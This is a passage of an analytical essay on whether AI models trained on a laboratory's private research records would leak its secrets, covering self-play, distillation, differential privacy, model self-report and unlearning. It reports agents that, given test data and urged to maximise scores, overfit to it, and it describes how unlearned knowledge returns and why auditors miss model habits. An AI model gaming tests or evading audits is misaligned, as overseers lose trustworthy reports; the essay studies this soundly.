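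The closest published work is *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), by Lin, Wang and colleagues, including researchers from Amazon. They ran 300 experiments, each of which changed how a small language model is built or trained. They then gave the model Qwen3.8-27B access to the record of these experiments in several ways and had it propose improvements for 10 tasks that weren't in the record. They carried out the proposals and measured how much the errors fell. Some tasks involved ordinary language models, which write text one piece at a time, and others involved diffusion models, which start from masked or noisy text and refine it.

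| How Qwen3.8-27B used the record | Average gain, ordinary models (thousandths of a bit per byte) | Average gain, diffusion models (hundredths of a nat per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −7.9 | −4.2 |
| Read all 300 results in its prompt | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| Trained to imitate the recorded proposals | −12.2 | −3.1 |
| Trained to imitate only the successful ones | −23.0 | −3.7 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | +17.1 | +7.1 |

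The model did much better after reading the record, so the record clearly contained useful lessons. But training the model to imitate the record didn't teach it those lessons, and for ordinary models this training made proposals worse on average.

In the invented laboratory, a model that copied the logs would propose changes of order half the time, and only 4% of its proposals would succeed, slightly fewer than the 4.5% of a newcomer who picks at random. A model trained this way learns to repeat the laboratory's choices without learning which choices would have been better. Copying only the 40 successes would raise the success rate to about 8%. The same approach didn't help Lin and colleagues, perhaps because it left their model with too few examples.

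Reinforcement learning worked better, but it needs a reward for every proposal. Lin and colleagues calculate that a typical training run would have to score 25,600 proposals. Each takes about 45 hours of chip time to carry out, so carrying them all out would take 1,152,000 hours and cost over $16 million. Instead, they had another language model read part of the record and predict how well each proposal would do, and used those predictions as the reward. They periodically carried out some of the most promising proposals and added the real results to the record. Without these updates, the predictions eventually became worse than random.

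This supports step 2. A model can acquire better research judgement from a record of experiments, but it may need to learn from their outcomes and not just read the logs. The experiment still differs from the missing one in two important ways. The record came from a library of known techniques, so it held few or no secrets. The model that predicted the results also used its general knowledge, and some of what Qwen3.8-27B learned must have come from that knowledge.

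*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a related study by many of the same researchers, is relevant to the rival's case. The researchers collected 2,653 experiments from nine projects, which had used about 172,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. They gave a model some of the results in its prompt, without changing its weights, and asked it to predict the outcomes of other experiments. They scored its predicted ranking of those experiments with a correlation, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means the ranking is unrelated to the actual one.

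Results from the same project raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77, and results from other projects raised it from 0.63 to 0.73. The two averages cover different projects, but one project, a small language model called OLMo3-100M, appears in both. Its own results raised the correlation by 0.28 and other projects' results by 0.14, though on different test experiments. So about half of the benefit seems to come from lessons that other projects could have supplied.

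Results from other projects can also mislead. Variants of Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training, had mostly helped elsewhere, so a simple statistical method that looks for similar past experiments predicted that one variant would help a project called Nanochat. The variant made Nanochat's model worse, because Nanochat already used Muon. The language model had predicted this result almost exactly without seeing any records.

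Still, the other projects' records would have been valuable to a competitor. Wang and colleagues had the model choose 3 of 16 possible experiments for a project based on Qwen3, after it had read results only from OLMo3, Marin and Nanochat. The share of the possible improvement it lost by missing the best experiment was 78% smaller than when it had no records.

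## Could a model reach the same competence without the secrets?

A rival without access to the laboratory's records can still read papers, run its own experiments and let its models practise. So some of the research competence that step 3 attributes to the private record might come from practice, which any well-funded developer could provide.

To keep the sources apart, let $P$ again stand for public material and $R$ for the private research record. Let $T$ stand for the model's own trial and error on problems that any developer could set, such as mathematics with known answers or code with automatic tests. The competence of a model trained on all three is

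$$C(P+T+R) = C(P) + \big[C(P+T)-C(P)\big] + \big[C(P+T+R)-C(P+T)\big]$$

Suppose a model trained on public material solves 40 of 100 research problems. Adding the laboratory's secret research record alone would raise this to 55, practice alone to 60, and both together to 65, because they partly teach the same lessons. The record adds 15 problems on its own, but a rival's model that has practised without it would solve only 5 fewer than the laboratory's, so only those 5 depend on the secrets.

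The way a model practises can also be secret, such as an unusually good method of scoring its attempts. But training a model with a secret method doesn't teach it what the method is, so the secret stays in the code and with the staff.

### Chess without a record

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, became stronger than any human at chess without seeing a single human game. Silver and colleagues (2018) describe it in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*. They gave it the rules and a neural network with random weights. For any position $s$, the network computes

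$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each legal move and $v$ predicts the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, the program explores about 800 continuations, mostly those that the network rates highly or that have looked good so far. It then chooses its move according to $\boldsymbol\pi$, the share of the search that went to each move. This is usually a better guide than $\mathbf{p}$, because it comes from looking ahead.

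The program plays both sides until the game ends with a result $z$. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol\pi^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the network misjudges who will win, and the second is large when it gives a low probability to moves that the search prefers. The third term keeps the weights from growing too large. With better weights, the next search finds better moves, which become the targets for the next round of training.

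AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours. The full training took nine hours and 44 million games. An earlier version of the paper reports that AlphaZero discovered all twelve of the most common human openings by itself and played them often during training. (Researchers have since extracted ideas from it that were new even to grandmasters.)

If a chess school had kept those openings secret and hidden its notebooks from AlphaZero, the program would still have become just as strong and found the openings itself.

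AI research allows far fewer trials than chess. DeepMind used 5,000 chips to play the 44 million games, or about 3.7 seconds of chip time per game. Lin and colleagues' experiments on small language models took about 45 hours each, roughly 44,000 times as long, though on a different kind of chip. At these rates, one chip could play 960 losing games of chess in an hour but would need almost five years to repeat the invented laboratory's 960 failures. Training runs for leading models use far more chip time than that.

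### Four months from o1 to R1

Despite these costs, developers have sometimes quickly caught up with a competitor that kept its methods secret. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The company published test scores but few details of the training, and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1, along with its weights and a paper on how it had trained the model.

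Much of R1's ability seems to have come from practice. In one experiment, DeepSeek rewarded a base model mainly for correct answers that a program could check. The model's accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, notes that openly available models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4 and that R1 didn't fully close the gap either.

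R1 was not a completely independent discovery. OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked, so others knew where to look. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the concept of reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer.

DeepSeek may also have had more direct help through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times it had seen some evidence of this. When Nature later reviewed the R1 paper, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that its base model had probably been trained on some AI-written text from the web. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success partly to distillation from reasoning models. They don't say whose models, and DeepSeek also distilled its own, so this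 doesn't settle the dispute. If OpenAI is right, the case is weaker evidence for rediscovery and stronger evidence that a model's outputs can reveal what its developer wanted to keep secret.

Catching up also cost more than the famous $5.6 million, which is what DeepSeek reported in computing costs for the final training run of V3, the model from which it built R1. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this figure excluded earlier research and test runs, and they cite an analysts' estimate of well over $500 million for the company's hardware. That hardware had other uses too, so the difference isn't simply the cost of failed experiments. But the R1 paper describes two of DeepSeek's failed approaches, including a tree search inspired by AlphaZero's, so competitors who read it can avoid repeating them.

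More recent models have followed with a similar delay. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had been four months behind the best closed models on average since January. For each day, its researchers found the last date on which the leading model of the time was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The lag grows to six months if the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher. Even that may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best models. The lag also varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

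These figures measure general ability, not research judgement. The open models could have caught up through published papers, practice, distillation or newly hired staff, and the figures don't show which.

### Where the gains came from

Published papers may contain most of what has made AI systems better. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the progress in language models to particular innovations. The earlier research behind the RAND study's eight-month halving time had estimated a 22,000-fold saving in computing power from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without various innovations, extrapolated to the scale of 2023's large models, and could account for a saving of about 3,360-fold.

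| Innovation | Estimated saving at 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| The transformer, in place of an older network called the LSTM | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| The smaller changes, combined | 2.6-fold | 12% |

(The savings multiply, so the shares use logarithms. The first two rows together make up $\ln(352 \times 3.7)/\ln(3360) \approx 0.88$ of the total.) Both large innovations are public. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017 and DeepMind published the better balance in 2022, so a research model can learn about them without access to any company's records.

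But Gundlach and colleagues didn't test any secret methods, so they could hardly have found that such methods mattered. They acknowledge this, and note that the factor of 6.5 they couldn't explain may include better data or many other, smaller innovations. A newsletter post from Epoch AI argues that most of the progress might be due to better data, which is what the invented laboratory is working on. The post also criticises an earlier version of the study for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude in computing power. The revised version still relies on models with at most 29 million weights.

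Their results also suggest one reason why private records could be valuable. Let $f(C)$ be the saving from a new method, so that it needs only $C/f(C)$ of computing power to match what the old method achieves with $C$. If the avoidable part of the error falls as $aC^{-\alpha}$ with the old method and as $a'C^{-\alpha'}$ with the new one, setting the two errors equal gives

$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1-\alpha/\alpha'}$$

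The saving therefore grows with scale whenever $\alpha'$ is larger than $\alpha$. In the experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach a modest level of error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. An innovation like this can look unimpressive in small trials, and some might even do harm at small scale but help at large scale. A developer with records of many large runs can see which small gains grew, but anyone else has to pay for large runs to find out.

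Lessons from expensive runs can still be short. "The transformer's advantage grows with scale" would fit easily on a list of secrets, but the argument depends on lessons that wouldn't. The smaller changes are more likely to provide them. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the innovations in a small model, the total saving was little more than a third of the product of the separate savings. The value of one change therefore depends on which others a developer already uses, and a laboratory could learn a great many conditional lessons of this kind. By this estimate, however, all the smaller changes together account for only about an eighth of the progress.

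This estimate measures the value of discoveries already made. It doesn't count the failed attempts that came first, and research judgement saves money by avoiding such failures. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from a record of failures. For example, researchers long believed that a simple training method called SGD was inherently worse for transformers than a newer one called Adam. A later study, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, found only a very small difference with the right settings. A model trained on the old failures would probably have learned to avoid SGD.

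### Research without a score

Practice works best when a program can score every attempt. On the TasteVal tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn designed for easy checking and quick feedback, the best model beat the human experts. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that no program could score. Agents worked on the central questions of two papers that were submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. The papers' own authors then graded the agents' work as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

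One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect that the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, web access, rented chips for experiments, and $3,000 to spend on the model.

The agents did nearly all of the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and they started with ideas much like the authors' own. But the authors scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had dropped their best ideas after tests too small to show whether those ideas worked. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but chose a method after 5. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent days supporting a negative result. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later identified, but the agents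 mostly responded by adding caveats.

Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent. As a check, Kirgis and colleagues gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol, which used up the same budget in just over two days and still ran experiments that were too small.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Newer models may do better.

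Still, the result doesn't rule out that private records could help, since whatever Opus 4.8 had learned was not enough. (If its training included Anthropic's own records, those weren't enough either.) But the missing skills don't look like secrets. The graders, who worked at the University of Toronto and the UK AI Security Institute, could tell when an experiment was too small to support its conclusion. They presumably hadn't learned this from a leading developer's private logs.

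A developer's private record might still be a convenient source of such skills, because it shows when researchers gave up on an idea, which published papers usually leave out. A university's records could teach the same thing. Practice might also work if AI reviewers could provide the missing score. But both papers were poor, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise good research or just reject everything.

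### How long does a lesson stay valuable?

The value of a truly secret lesson depends on how long rivals would take to find it. A rival without the invented laboratory's prior could try each kind of change 50 times. At the laboratory's success rates, it would get about 5 improvements from changes to the share of code, 1 from filtering and perhaps none from order, which is enough to suggest where to look. Those 150 runs would produce about 7 improvements, which someone with the prior could find in about 70 runs. Stealing the prior would therefore give the rival a one-time saving of about 80 runs.

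Eighty runs cost $80,000 at $1,000 each, but $80 million at $1 million each. More complicated lessons also take longer to rediscover. Suppose order matters only for small models with a high share of code and little filtering. Those three conditions have eight combinations, so testing each one 50 times would take 400 runs. A rival might never run that many tests, though a lesson that applies so rarely is also worth less.

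A developer can lose an advantage as soon as someone else publishes the insight behind it. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing computing power between model size and training text, which led to models that were too large for the amount of text. A 2022 DeepMind paper corrected the rule. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction saves almost three-quarters of the computing power at 2023 scale. A developer that had found it privately would have had a large advantage until DeepMind's paper came out, and almost none afterwards. Other insights may give an advantage for longer, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the range at weeks to years.

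Step 3 therefore holds only for lessons that a model learns from the record and that rivals' models can't yet get from papers or practice. Each lesson loses its value as others find it, but the number of such lessons need not shrink, because a working laboratory keeps adding to its record. A developer that stays four months ahead always has roughly four months' worth of lessons to protect. It could train a model for outsiders on records from several years ago and probably reveal little of value, but that model would also have little judgement that rivals' models lacked.

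## Does a model give a secret away by acting on it?

A model that has learned a laboratory's recent lessons is useful only if somebody can ask it for advice. Even if those lessons are dispositions that nobody can look up, they change the recommendations that people see when they ask.

### What one recommendation reveals

The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement of any real model. Suppose a laboratory has compared two training methods and kept secret which one won. To an outsider, both are equally likely. A user asks the model which method to use, and it recommends the winner with probability $p$. A guess would be right half the time, so the user gains

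$$g = p - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Information theory measures how much the answer reveals in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. A single recommendation reveals

$$I = 1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $H(p)$, the binary entropy, is the uncertainty that remains after the user has seen the recommendation.

| Probability of recommending the winner | Gain over guessing | Bits revealed by one answer |
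|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.029 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.189 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.531 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The answer reveals something about the secret unless $p = 0.5$, in which case the advice is no better than a guess. Training the model to recommend the worse method most of the time wouldn't hide the secret either, because a user who noticed could do the opposite. The same is true with more than two methods. If the recommendations don't depend on the secret, following them is no better than guessing, so any advice that the secret improves must reveal some of it.

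Advice with a small gain reveals very little, though. The leak is then about $2.9\,g^2$ bits, so halving the gain cuts the leak to a quarter. Four recommendations on unrelated questions, each with a gain of 0.1, give the same total gain as one with a gain of 0.4, but together they reveal 0.116 bits instead of 0.531.

Users can, however, ask the same question more than once and take the majority answer. If the model is right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five answers is right 68.3% of the time, and the majority of about 40 is right 90% of the time. If the model gives the same answer every time, repetition adds nothing. Real models probably fall between these two cases.

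A recommendation also doesn't include the reason for it. A rival who hears "vary the share of code" learns which kind of change the invented laboratory favours, but not that changes of order succeed only once in 100 tries. The rival still avoids wasting runs on changes of order.

The calculation assumes that the user sees the recommendation. A developer could instead have the model choose the method, run it internally and hand over only the finished product. Whether the method stays secret then depends on how easily outsiders can infer it from the product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders may be able to work out part of a model's architecture from its outputs and speed, while a subtle training trick can leave no obvious sign. A research model that gives advice removes the protection such a trick would otherwise have, because it may recommend the trick to the user.

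### Why hiding single records doesn't help

*Differential privacy* seems like a natural remedy, because it limits what a trained model can reveal about its training records. The developer adds randomness to the training procedure $M$. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

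With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, adding or removing one log changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.01, so nobody who questions the model can tell with any confidence whether that log was in the training data.

But differential privacy is meant to hide single records while still letting the model learn what they have in common. A hospital, for example, may want a model to learn which symptoms predict a disease without revealing who has it. In the invented laboratory, the secret is what the records have in common. The success rate for changes of order hardly depends on any one of the 500 logs, so a model can learn it under differential privacy and then reveal it.

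The guarantee gets weaker for groups of records. Applying the inequality once for each of $k$ records gives a factor of $e^{k\varepsilon}$, a result known as group privacy. For 1,000 records that share one lesson, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ for each, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. An answer that the model would give once in 22,000 times without those records could be almost certain with them. The real effect may be much smaller, but an upper limit this high guarantees hardly any protection.

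The developer could instead treat the whole research record as a single unit and require $\varepsilon = 0.01$ for all of it. Then the limit applies to useful results as well. In the invented laboratory, a newcomer who picks at random proposes a successful change 4.5% of the time. If a model without the record would do the same, training on the record could raise this to at most $4.5\% \times 1.01 \approx 4.55\%$. Reaching the 10% of someone who knows to vary the code share would require at least

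$$\varepsilon = \ln\frac{0.10}{0.045} \approx 0.8$$

for the record as a whole. For this method, the strong form of the argument is essentially right, since any setting strict enough to hide the lesson also removes the benefit of having learned it.

Differential privacy could still protect a secret that appears in only one file, and the best ratio might be such a secret. But if hundreds of configuration files repeat the ratio, protecting it raises the same problem as protecting the lesson about order.

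### Can a model put its lessons into words?

A rival who relies on a model's advice gets one choice at a time. An explicit rule would be worth more because it also covers cases the rival never asked about. On this argument, a model probably couldn't state such a rule if no document in its training data had stated it.

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) showed that models can sometimes infer a fact that no training document states. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of the distance or direction between known cities and five hidden cities, which had names like "City 50337". One of the hidden cities was Paris, but no document said so, and every known city was at least 2,000 km from the hidden city it was paired with. When asked which city a name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. They could also often pick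 a typical food of the hidden city from a list that included food from neighbouring countries.

Another of their tasks resembles the prior in the invented laboratory. The researchers trained models on the results of coin flips, one or more at a time, where some coins landed heads 70% of the time and others 80%. Telling these two rates apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so no small set of documents contained the answer. The models often gave the wrong rate when asked, but models trained on the 80% coin gave the answer "0.8" a higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin. This difference correctly classified 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. The laboratory's success rates of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 are easier to tell apart than the coins' rates.

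The models did worse when the hidden rule was more complicated. After training on pairs of inputs and outputs, GPT-3.5 could write down simple functions such as $x + 14$, but it had trouble with functions that both multiplied and added. In the hardest task, each training document used one of two functions without naming either. The models did poorly when asked to choose the right pair from a list, though better than the baseline. A laboratory's lessons that hold only under certain conditions are probably more like this last task, since nobody has named them or marked which logs they apply to.

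Treutlein and colleagues warned that the ability was unreliable and thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 would show it in situations that mattered for safety. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two. Current models are far more capable, so those failure rates are a poor guide to what a research model could state today.

Models can sometimes describe their habits, as well as facts like the name of a city. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, found that models trained to behave in particular ways could describe that behaviour without being trained to describe it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these tests on openly available models with 9 to 32 billion weights. They trained one model to prefer risky bets, another to write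 insecure code, and others to steer the user into saying a particular word, either "ring" or "spring". Then they asked questions such as whether the model preferred risk or safety.

The researchers changed very little in each model. For a layer with weights $W$ and input $x$, they trained only the addition in

$$h = (W + \alpha\,BA)\,x$$

where $B$ is a single column of numbers, $A$ is a single row and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The addition can therefore push the layer's output only along one direction, $B$. They made this change in just one layer. The share of answers that fit the trained behaviour was 100% for risky bets, 85% for insecure code, 66% for "ring" and 56% for "spring". Larger changes to every layer gave similar results, though they did somewhat better on the two words.

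Adding one fixed direction to the model's internal activity worked about as well as the training. This suggests that a push towards risk may make the model both choose risky bets and answer "risk" when asked about itself, without any separate knowledge of its own habits. A rival would learn just as much from the answer either way.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour. Each model did this better than a different model trained on the same data, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. If this holds for research habits, a developer could learn things by questioning its model that it couldn't learn from a record of the model's choices.

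However, the ability to describe one habit doesn't seem to carry over to others. When Bozoukov and colleagues applied the direction for risky bets to questions about insecure code, at most 22% of the answers fit the trained behaviour. When they applied the direction for insecure code to questions about risky bets, about 11% did. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model that describes one of its habits accurately will also report the rest.

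The questions in these tests also contained strong hints. "Do you write secure or insecure code?" includes the right answer as one of two options, and one question about the secret word offered a list of ten words. Like the visitors to Collins's laser laboratories, someone questioning a research model may not know to ask about a habit nobody suspects, such as always checking one particular setting first.

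### Learning from examples

People can also learn from a model that gives no explanation in words. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) taught chess grandmasters some of the ideas that AlphaZero had developed by playing against itself. They looked for directions in the program's internal activity that corresponded to plans in its play. They kept an idea only if it was useful and new. They judged usefulness by whether the idea could be taught to another AI program that lacked it, and novelty by whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could represent it better than patterns from human games.

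The researchers turned each idea into chess positions, with AlphaZero's choice of move as the solution. Four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, first tried to solve a set of positions. They then studied the same positions along with the program's calculations, and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas. Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
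|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

With 12 or 16 positions in each stage, these percentages amount to 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after. The fourth player solved just one more position. The figures are only suggestive, because no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's calculations and the final positions may have been easier.

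In one example of what the players had to learn, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a good square in an early position. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where it provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The advance left the opposing king weaker many moves later. After seeing the program's calculations, the grandmaster called the detour "clever". He had found none of the program's plans in the first four positions for this idea, but he found two in the last four.

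The players sometimes failed to learn. They often mentioned the program's move in their comments on the final positions but chose another, perhaps because they trusted their established principles more. Schut and colleagues described the ideas in words, for instance as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, but that description would hardly help anybody choose a move. The players learned from worked positions, much as the Glasgow group learned from watching Checkhov hang a crystal.

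This is a problem for a developer that relies on its lessons being tacit. A research model's proposals are worked examples too, and a rival's researchers are experts who could learn from them. But the grandmasters had better material than a customer would normally get. Researchers with full access to AlphaZero had chosen the most instructive positions, and the grandmasters saw its calculations as well as its moves. A customer sees whatever answers come up, perhaps without any reasoning.

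A rival's models could learn from such answers as well, through distillation, without anyone having to state a rule.

### How short can a research strategy be?

Teaching the lessons in the grandmaster study took dozens of positions, but teaching a strategy for training AI models may take much less. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had one Claude Opus agent improve a model by trial and error for up to several hundred rounds on each of eight tasks. The tasks included classifying images, training a small language model and predicting which answers people prefer. A second agent read the full log and condensed the successful strategy into a note of at most 32 tokens. A third agent got only this note, the training data and some starter code, and tried to reproduce the result.

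The third agent matched the first agent's score to within 5%, or beat it, at 38 of 41 stages of improvement. Two of the three failures involved the image dataset ImageNet, and the other involved CIFAR-10, a smaller one. Using notes of 64 tokens did not improve this result. With no note, the third agent only did about as well as the first agent's first attempt.

The researchers tested one strategy with even shorter notes. The first agent had made about 30 non-standard choices in training a small language model. Notes of 16 tokens preserved the result, but performance fell sharply at 8 tokens, when the note no longer had room for details such as how much text to process at each step. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a 32-token note contains at most

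$$32 \times \log_2 100{,}000 \approx 530 \text{ bits}$$

or less than 70 bytes. Anybody could memorise the strategy or repeat it over the phone.

The 5% margin makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. For classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the agent without a note reached 91.1% accuracy, and the best models in a related experiment reached about 94.3%. For predicting people's income from census data, the figures were 79.2% and 81.9%. Both gaps are under 5%, so an agent without a note would probably have passed on these two tasks, which account for 8 of the 41 stages. But some other tasks were clearer successes. On artificial gene data, for instance, accuracy was 61.8% without a note and about 75% for the best models.

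A second experiment limited what the first agent could learn from its tests. After each attempt, the agent got one bit instead of a score, telling it only whether the new model was the best so far. In all eight tasks it did about as well as an agent that saw the scores, or slightly better. With up to 50 attempts and 7 improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of feedback up to the seventh improvement, so the feedback carried about 24 bits of information. The agent could still learn from the training data, but it needed very little information from the tests.

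The feedback in this experiment came from real tests, but a research model that predicted results accurately could supply the same kind of information. Even if the model only answered "better" or "not better", it could help a rival a good deal, so a developer can't assume that short answers are safe.

Bertran and colleagues also let agents cheat by giving them direct access to the test data and urging them to maximise their scores. At 38 of 102 stages, the agents then scored more than 10% better on the test data than on data they had never seen. None of these 38 results could be reproduced from a 128-token note. The gains depended on the particular test examples, which a short note can't contain, so the strategies that fit into a short note were the ones that also worked on unseen data.

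The third agent was already an expert, so the study may not contradict Collins, whose laser builders failed even with detailed documents. The note "12L" is enough for a reader who knows that it means a 12-layer network and can write the code for it. The strategies also combined familiar methods, and none of the work depended on physical technique, such as applying the right amount of grease.

The result doesn't apply equally to everything a research model learns. The second agent read the log, not a trained model's weights, so the experiment doesn't show that a model's own dispositions can be condensed in the same way. The notes also described the winning strategy, which is like the best ratio in the invented laboratory, but not how to choose the next experiment on a new problem, so an agent with a perfect 32-token recipe for one language model might have no better research taste than before.

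### Rivals and auditors

If the lessons can each be stated in a sentence, they are less tacit than claimed, and the weak form of the argument is less convincing. A developer could have an agent read its research record and write the lessons down, but each lesson could also leak in a single sentence.

These effects don't cancel out, because a rival benefits from partial success, while an auditor needs a complete list. Suppose a model has learned ten lessons and a questioner can get it to state each one with probability 0.56, the rate at which GPT-3.5 named the hidden cities. A rival would learn five or six of them on average. If success on each lesson is independent, an auditor's chance of getting all ten is $0.56^{10}$, or about 0.3%. A technique good enough for a rival could therefore be almost useless for proving a model safe to release.

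An auditor on the developer's staff has better access than a rival. The auditor can read the record, ask about each lesson by name and examine the weights, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero. A rival may have only the model's answers, and the developer can limit how many questions each customer asks.

This advantage is smallest for the narrow, conditional lessons that the argument depends on most. Suppose the model has learned the few conditions under which order matters but can't state them. The auditor won't find the lesson unless somebody thinks to ask about that combination of conditions. A customer whose project meets them will get good advice about order, and will learn what works in that case but not when else it applies.

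## Can what was learned from secrets be kept apart or removed?

An auditor who has to find each lesson in a finished model will probably miss some. A developer could avoid this search by treating the whole research record as one block and controlling its combined effect on the model. Researchers have developed several methods that do this, mostly to keep dangerous knowledge out of AI models, so nearly all of their tests concern knowledge of a subject and none measures research judgement.

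### Erasing a subject after training

*Unlearning* changes the weights of a finished model so that it loses its knowledge of a subject. In a common method called RMU, the developer collects documents on the subject and trains the model a little further to scramble the internal activity these documents produce. The developer doesn't have to list individual facts, so the invented laboratory could use its 500 logs on changes of order.

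The knowledge often comes back quickly, though. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of removing knowledge of biology from a small model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. They then retrained each version on biology articles and counted the steps until it predicted biology text as well as a model that had kept that knowledge.

| Method | Steps until the knowledge was back |
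|---|---|
| RMU after training | 50 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
| Confining biology to weights that the developer then deletes | 350 |

RMU apparently hid much of the knowledge without destroying it, since models never trained on the articles needed about seven times as many steps. Shilov and colleagues also cite Deeb and Roger (2024), who found that further training can often recover information that unlearning had suppressed.

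A thief might be able to recover suppressed knowledge without any text on that subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a related method called circuit breaking to suppress a model's knowledge of biological threats. When they then trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, the suppression soon stopped working. This matters for research secrets because a rival who stole a model after unlearning wouldn't have the laboratory's logs but could easily get public text.

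A developer might make unlearning last by distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one, since knowledge that never appears in the old model's outputs shouldn't reach the new one. O'Brien and colleagues mention a proof of concept by Lee and colleagues (2025), who used distillation to suppress knowledge in models with up to 500 million weights and tested them with up to 500 steps of retraining.

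But the new model also learns to do whatever the old one still does, so distillation could remove secret facts while passing on a secret habit based on them, such as varying the share of code first. Unlearning can also damage other abilities.

### Leaving the record out

The most reliable way to keep a model from learning a secret is to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biological threats. A program searched every document for words on a list, such as "pathogen", and kept any document with fewer than two of them. More than 90% of documents passed this test. A small language model could then judge the rest, but in the strictest version the researchers removed them all.

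The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the text that remained after filtering. These models did no better than chance on one test of threat-related knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated subjects. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards withstood.

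A developer can probably filter out its own research record more easily than hazardous biology, because it knows which files came from its own servers. Shilov and colleagues note that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The developer would still have to find copies of its secrets elsewhere, such as in a message to a supplier.

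O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. The laboratory's prior about changes of order is also a tendency, but a model can learn it only from the private logs, whereas it can pick up toxic language almost anywhere. So filtering should work for the prior too.

The drawback is that a model without the record has only the competence $C(P)$, so in the invented laboratory it might waste as many runs as a newcomer.

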